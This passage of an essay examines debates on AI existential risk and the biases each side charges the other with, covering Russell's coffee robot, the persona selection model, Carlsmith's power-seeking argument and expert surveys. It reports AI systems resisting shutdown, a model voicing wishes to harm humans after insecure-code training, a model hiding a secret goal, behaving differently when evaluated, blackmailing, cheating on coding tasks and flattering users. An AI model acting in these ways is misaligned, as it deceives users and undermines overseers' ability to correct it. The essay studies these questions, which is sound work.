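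LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, as they would to build cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could correct the robot's objective or build a second machine to stop it. Zador added that attacking humans would be risky for any robot that wasn't all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one could protect itself in many other ways. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and cited Facebook, which had set its system to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

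Russell's example shows that an AI could turn on people without a human-style lust for power. It doesn't show that a real AI would, because in his model the AI loses nothing by disabling the human. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, specifically whether people can specify good goals and correct bad ones in time. The Facebook case offers only limited reassurance, because that system couldn't stop engineers from changing its objective, and a superhuman AI might be able to.

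Natural selection could also start to operate on AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says this possibility gets surprisingly little attention in the debate, though, as its title indicates, it doesn't predict trouble soon. Selection favours whatever best evades attempts to destroy it, as with pests and resistant bacteria. If AI systems copied themselves with variations and without supervision, they could acquire the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun say they lack.

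### Assistants as characters

Today's AI assistants learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which plays no part in Yudkowsky's map or in Zador and LeCun's essay. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, think that this makes human comparisons useful. They explain why in *The Persona Selection Model*. Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue. To predict what a character in a story or a person on a forum will write next, the model has to represent that person's beliefs and aims, so it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it further on conversations, rewarding helpful answers. On this account, the second stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The researchers don't recommend treating the model itself as a person. They compare it to an author, and think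 discussing the Assistant's motives is as sensible as discussing those of a character in a novel.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from a model trained on examples of insecure code. The model began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the code mentioned neither. They explain that someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person. The wider change did not occur when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, because someone who writes bad code on request is only being helpful. Comparing the model to a person accounts for both results, and it is hard to see how treating AI as a simple machine would. But the researchers are largely explaining results they already knew, which is easier than predicting new ones.

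Models also describe themselves as human without being asked. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, while running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. There is also evidence from inside the models. Some patterns of activity appear when a model reads about people being secretive or sarcastic, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic too.

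Claude has no ancestors and no blazer, so anyone who took these statements literally would be badly misled. Comparing an assistant with a human helps people predict what it will say and do, but it is a poor guide to what the assistant is. Deep Blue had already shown that a machine can make a humanlike chess move by a very different method from a person's.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. One view is that the model only simulates characters and has no purposes of its own. Another is that it has hidden aims and plays the Assistant when that serves those aims. If it does have hidden aims, human comparisons could work well for years and then fail when the stakes were highest.

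### Stories that models learn from

If assistants are characters, stories about AI may influence what those characters are like. In one test that Marks and colleagues report, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, saying it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned to hide this from the user. An AI that cares only about paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal, and think the model borrowed it from such writing. The test isn't evidence that Claude had a secret goal, since the researchers supplied that idea themselves.

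Experiments with invented facts provide firmer evidence. In one, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In another, they trained a model on documents describing it as adding type hints, a kind of label in computer code, only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated.

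So text about an AI can change how that AI behaves. But the habits in these experiments were harmless, and the researchers wrote the documents specifically for them. The experiments don't show how strongly ordinary novels and film scripts affect a model, especially after developers have trained it to be helpful. Because such fiction might affect models, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

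This complicates Yudkowsky's rule against generalizing from fictional evidence. He and Muehlhauser treat films as uninformative because a screenwriter's choices don't affect what real machines do. Those choices may have some effect on language models, so fiction could influence what AI does. It would still be a poor guide to AI's behavior, because writers choose events for drama and models learn from much else besides fiction. If fiction does have this effect, essays warning that AI will turn on humanity, including Muehlhauser's, could have it too.

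### An AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis

In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser imagines an AI that might turn people into computing equipment to pursue a goal such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude did not try to turn people into computing equipment while working on it. The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

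The proof counts against the beliefs that machines can't do original mathematics and that great intelligence brings hostility. Muehlhauser's chapter depends on neither belief. He was writing about an AI whose overriding goal is a proof and which is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Claude was helping a mathematician with his problem and had no means of defeating humanity. A machine with dangerous goals but too little power to act on them might also have done the mathematics. The episode is therefore very weak evidence about what a superhuman AI would do.

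We can learn more from this case about the kind of machine Muehlhauser had in mind. The mathematician worked with Claude, a general assistant that its developers had trained to be helpful. In 2011 it was natural to imagine instead an AI that would prove the hypothesis because somebody had made that its goal. People could have predicted Claude's behaviour better by asking what a helpful colleague would do than by imagining a machine obsessed with prime numbers. The comparison with a colleague will keep working only if more powerful systems still get their motives from the characters they learned from human writing.

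## The case that the same biases can be charged to both sides

Muehlhauser uses the availability heuristic twice in chapter 6, with opposite results. It should make a war with machines seem likely, because people have seen one in films, and human extinction seem unlikely, because it has no precedent. Both effects are possible if people picture a war that humans survive and overlook a sudden, total defeat. But films could equally convince people that machines will turn on us, and so lead them to overrate every kind of AI disaster. We can't predict from the heuristic alone which of these will happen.

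Vivid detail has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky describes business students, about to travel to Bangkok, who said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home alone, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including that flight. A specific danger frightened them more than a general one. Yet he also warns that detailed reassurances create false confidence. Someone who gives five reasons why a technology can't destroy the world sounds thorough, even if the conclusion depends on all five being true.

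Both sides can also use the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, though it looks like better support for Muehlhauser. Psychology students in one study finished their theses 22 days later than they expected, and a week later than their own worst-case forecast. AI developers who plan like this will underestimate the work of making a machine safe, but also the work of building it, which would give everyone more time.

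Overconfidence is also a problem for both camps. When people gave odds of at least a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 90% of the time. This should trouble both a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and anyone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everybody.

### Villains and parables

The economist Robin Hanson has pointed to a bias that should make people too frightened. His 2008 post *The Bad Guy Bias* appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In it, he quotes a *Washington Post* article about experiments in which people found a tragedy worse when somebody had caused it than when nature, disease or apathy had. Hanson added that this bias should make people worry more about "evil alien intent" than about unintentional catastrophe.

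Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they should have been trying to understand how well-meaning projects go wrong. He thought the bias made people fear the wrong thing, which is compatible with their worrying too little about well-meaning projects.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a reason to think Hanson's point applies even to Muehlhauser's imagined AI, which bears nobody any malice. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI seeking power would be trying to defeat the people containing it. An opponent with plans is just what we would expect to trigger the bad guy bias. Such an opponent would also be a good reason to worry if it is on its way, but experiments on how people react to villains can't show whether it is.

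In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, accuse the other side of relying on fiction. They examine Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is about an invented AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs would have alien motives includes a dialogue between two aliens and several scenes at an imaginary company, but they say it cites effectively no empirical research. They call the method closer to theology than to science.

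An author can use a parable to explain an argument without offering it as evidence, so the amount of fiction in the book is little reason to doubt its argument. Barnett and his colleagues make a better objection when they say that the theory fits any observation. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence about an AI's motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

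Defenders answer that some dangerous behaviour is useful only to a very capable system, so its absence in weaker ones proves little. They add that an argument can be sound before anyone has tested it. This is reasonable, but people who rely on it should say what they would expect to see as systems become more capable if they were wrong. Their critics are also extrapolating, from machines that people can still correct to machines that people may be unable to correct.

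Both sides also interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and see alien drives behind them. Barnett and colleagues see the behaviour as humanlike and rare. Even if they are right, a humanlike motive can still be dangerous in a machine that nobody can overrule.

Barnett and colleagues make their most useful argument against an analogy used by Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare training an AI to natural selection. Natural selection gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. But it can change only an organism's genes, which hold nothing that the organism learns in its lifetime, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect developers to get something much closer to what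 they train for. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't show that the result will be close enough, because the connections are adjusted automatically to improve a score and developers don't know what most of them do.

Yudkowsky has been accused of generalizing from fictional evidence in another of his stories, a dialogue in which two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about what they will find on a planet. The planet turns out to be Earth, which matches Klurl's examples remarkably well. A reader on Less Wrong objected that this made Klurl's reasoning look far more accurate than it was. Another replied that a story is fair if its outcome is typical of real life. A story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, but one in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is not. On this view, judging whether a story about AI is fair requires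 first deciding what AI is likely to do, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

For Muehlhauser, a good outcome from AI is the one that needs everything to go right. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, arranged the problem the other way round. In his argument, catastrophe needs six things to be true by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would let them do, at a cost someone will pay.
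2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

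Carlsmith assigned each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. This gave an estimate of about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022.

Nate Soares thought this estimate far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that a long chain of premises lowers the final probability whatever the subject. Suppose someone is unsure about every premise and gives each one 50%. Six premises then yield a 1.6% chance of catastrophe (1 in 64), three yield 12.5%, and two yield 25%. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, sets out a version with only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If the argument is instead framed so that survival requires six things to go right, the same 50% guesses make catastrophe 98.4% likely.

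Soares tried the calculation with his own probabilities, then sketched a possible chain for survival using illustrative figures rather than his own estimates.

| Chain | Probability of each step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: six steps to catastrophe | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | about 5% |
| Soares: the same six steps | 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95%, 100% | about 69% |
| Soares: three steps to catastrophe | 85%, 95%, 95% | about 77% |
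| Soares's sketch: three steps to survival | 50%, 75%, 60% | 77.5% |

The three conditions for survival are at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities gives humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Both sides can therefore appeal to people's tendency to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's chain can use it to argue that people overestimate the risk of catastrophe, while someone who accepts Soares's can use it, as Muehlhauser does, to argue that they overestimate the chance of survival.

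Carlsmith rightly replied that some events really do require several unlikely things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks. The skill is in choosing steps that match the problem's actual structure. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If humanity would survive in half of the cases where at least one condition fails, its chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 61%.

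Success at several steps can also have the same cause. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and put his chance of completing all six at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. If he was a better campaigner than Silver supposed, that helped him at every stage, so each success should have raised the estimate for the next one.

Shared causes complicate Soares's position too. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res), he lists many things that must go right and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He concedes that they are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competently humanity acts, and that this makes the chance of survival higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He stays pessimistic because he thinks humanity handled COVID-19 badly and will handle AI no better. One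 commenter objected that he had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

Apart from the arithmetic, Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about what would happen in the world, and neither could settle that by diagnosing the other's biases. Carlsmith thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, governments would ban research and perhaps threaten to bomb computing centres. Soares grants that this might work, but doubts that an AI that could do so much damage would stop short of killing everyone.

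### Yudkowsky's warning and his own record

Econlib (2007) quotes Hanson's observation that each side in a controversy needs a theory of bias to explain why reasonable people disagree with it, and that "we are not critical enough about these bias theories". Hanson's *In bias, meta is max* (2008) quotes a review in *Science* which concluded that people exaggerate the effect of bias on others' judgements while denying its effect on their own.

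Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives the same warning and supports it with an experiment. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those who knew most about politics were the most biased, because they had more knowledge to use against those arguments. Yudkowsky concludes that by teaching readers another bias they can accuse people of, he may have harmed them by turning them into what he calls sophisticated arguers, who can find a bias in anything they don't want to hear. In his essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he says he now tries never to bring up overconfidence without giving this warning first.

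His rule is therefore to point out factual errors before discussing psychology. He imagines a novel about an asteroid destroying civilisation. Critics might call it apocalyptic and immature, but they would have to study astronomy to estimate the yearly chance of an impact.

By this rule, Barnett and colleagues' point about genes and training is a proper objection, but their comparison with theology isn't. Muehlhauser also does poorly, since he diagnoses bias in his readers before making most of his case.

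In *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that some 15 to 20 years earlier, he and others told Yudkowsky and his fellow worriers that they had obviously read too much science fiction. He now thinks that we are living in a science-fiction story. The progress of AI since then shows that the remark about Yudkowsky's reading habits had little to do with the question, though it doesn't prove him right about extinction.

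Yudkowsky's own judgement of AI has been uneven, since he was prominent in warning about it but underrated the technique that produced today's systems. In his other 2008 chapter, on AI as a risk, he discussed early researchers who had expected layered neural networks to be intelligent once trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting the connections to reduce errors. He thought their wishful thinking was more like alchemy than civil engineering. Today's AI assistants are neural networks trained by that method, on a vastly larger scale. He may have been right that those researchers had no good reason for their confidence, but anyone who relied on the comparison to predict what would work would have been badly misled.

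He was harder on one of his own forecasts. He had once given a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By 2008 he thought this was "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. The forecast looks better now than when he disowned it. By 2025 machines could hold a conversation and write working programs, although none outperformed people at nearly all mental tasks. His criticism still holds, because he had no method that could justify so narrow a range, however accurate the forecast turned out to be.

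### What the public and the experts believe

If people's intuitions made them complacent about AI, surveys should find them calm. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This suggests that people aren't generally complacent, though they may want slower development because they fear for their jobs and still think extinction absurd. A poll can't establish whether they worry too little or too much, because nobody knows how much worry is correct.

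Surveys of experts can at least show what correlates with concern about AI. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew and how they reacted to the field's arguments. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

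This finding gives Muehlhauser some support, since it suggests that some experts are calm because they haven't encountered the argument. But the survey doesn't show that learning the argument causes concern. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and those who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a more direct test in 2024. It had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss their reasons at length. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

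The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or expected very different things in the next few years. The groups differed more about the long run and about how readily the world changes. Sceptics gave more weight to how rarely such upheavals have happened, and wanted strong evidence before expecting one.

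The worried could accuse the sceptics of being unable to imagine an event without precedent, and the sceptics could accuse the worried of talking themselves into a vivid story. But the sceptics could evidently imagine an unprecedented disaster, because they gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The worried gave 40%. This question covered milder harms than one about extinction alone, so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the dispute seems to be about how soon and how suddenly things will change. That is a difference in premises, although bias may have helped to form the premises on either side.

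In 2016, Muehlhauser looked for the kind of evidence that chapter 6 lacks by reviewing past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was even then. A few famous failed predictions from those years are easy to recall, so sceptics who dismiss new forecasts because they think the old ones were all absurd may also be relying on the availability heuristic.

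In 2019 Muehlhauser published a second review, of forecasts on any subject that looked ten or more years ahead. He wanted to know how accurate they tend to be, but found it hard to learn much. Many were too vague to check, forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their results with. Showing that people lean towards calm about distant dangers would require a long series of such forecasts and their outcomes, and he could not find a usable one.
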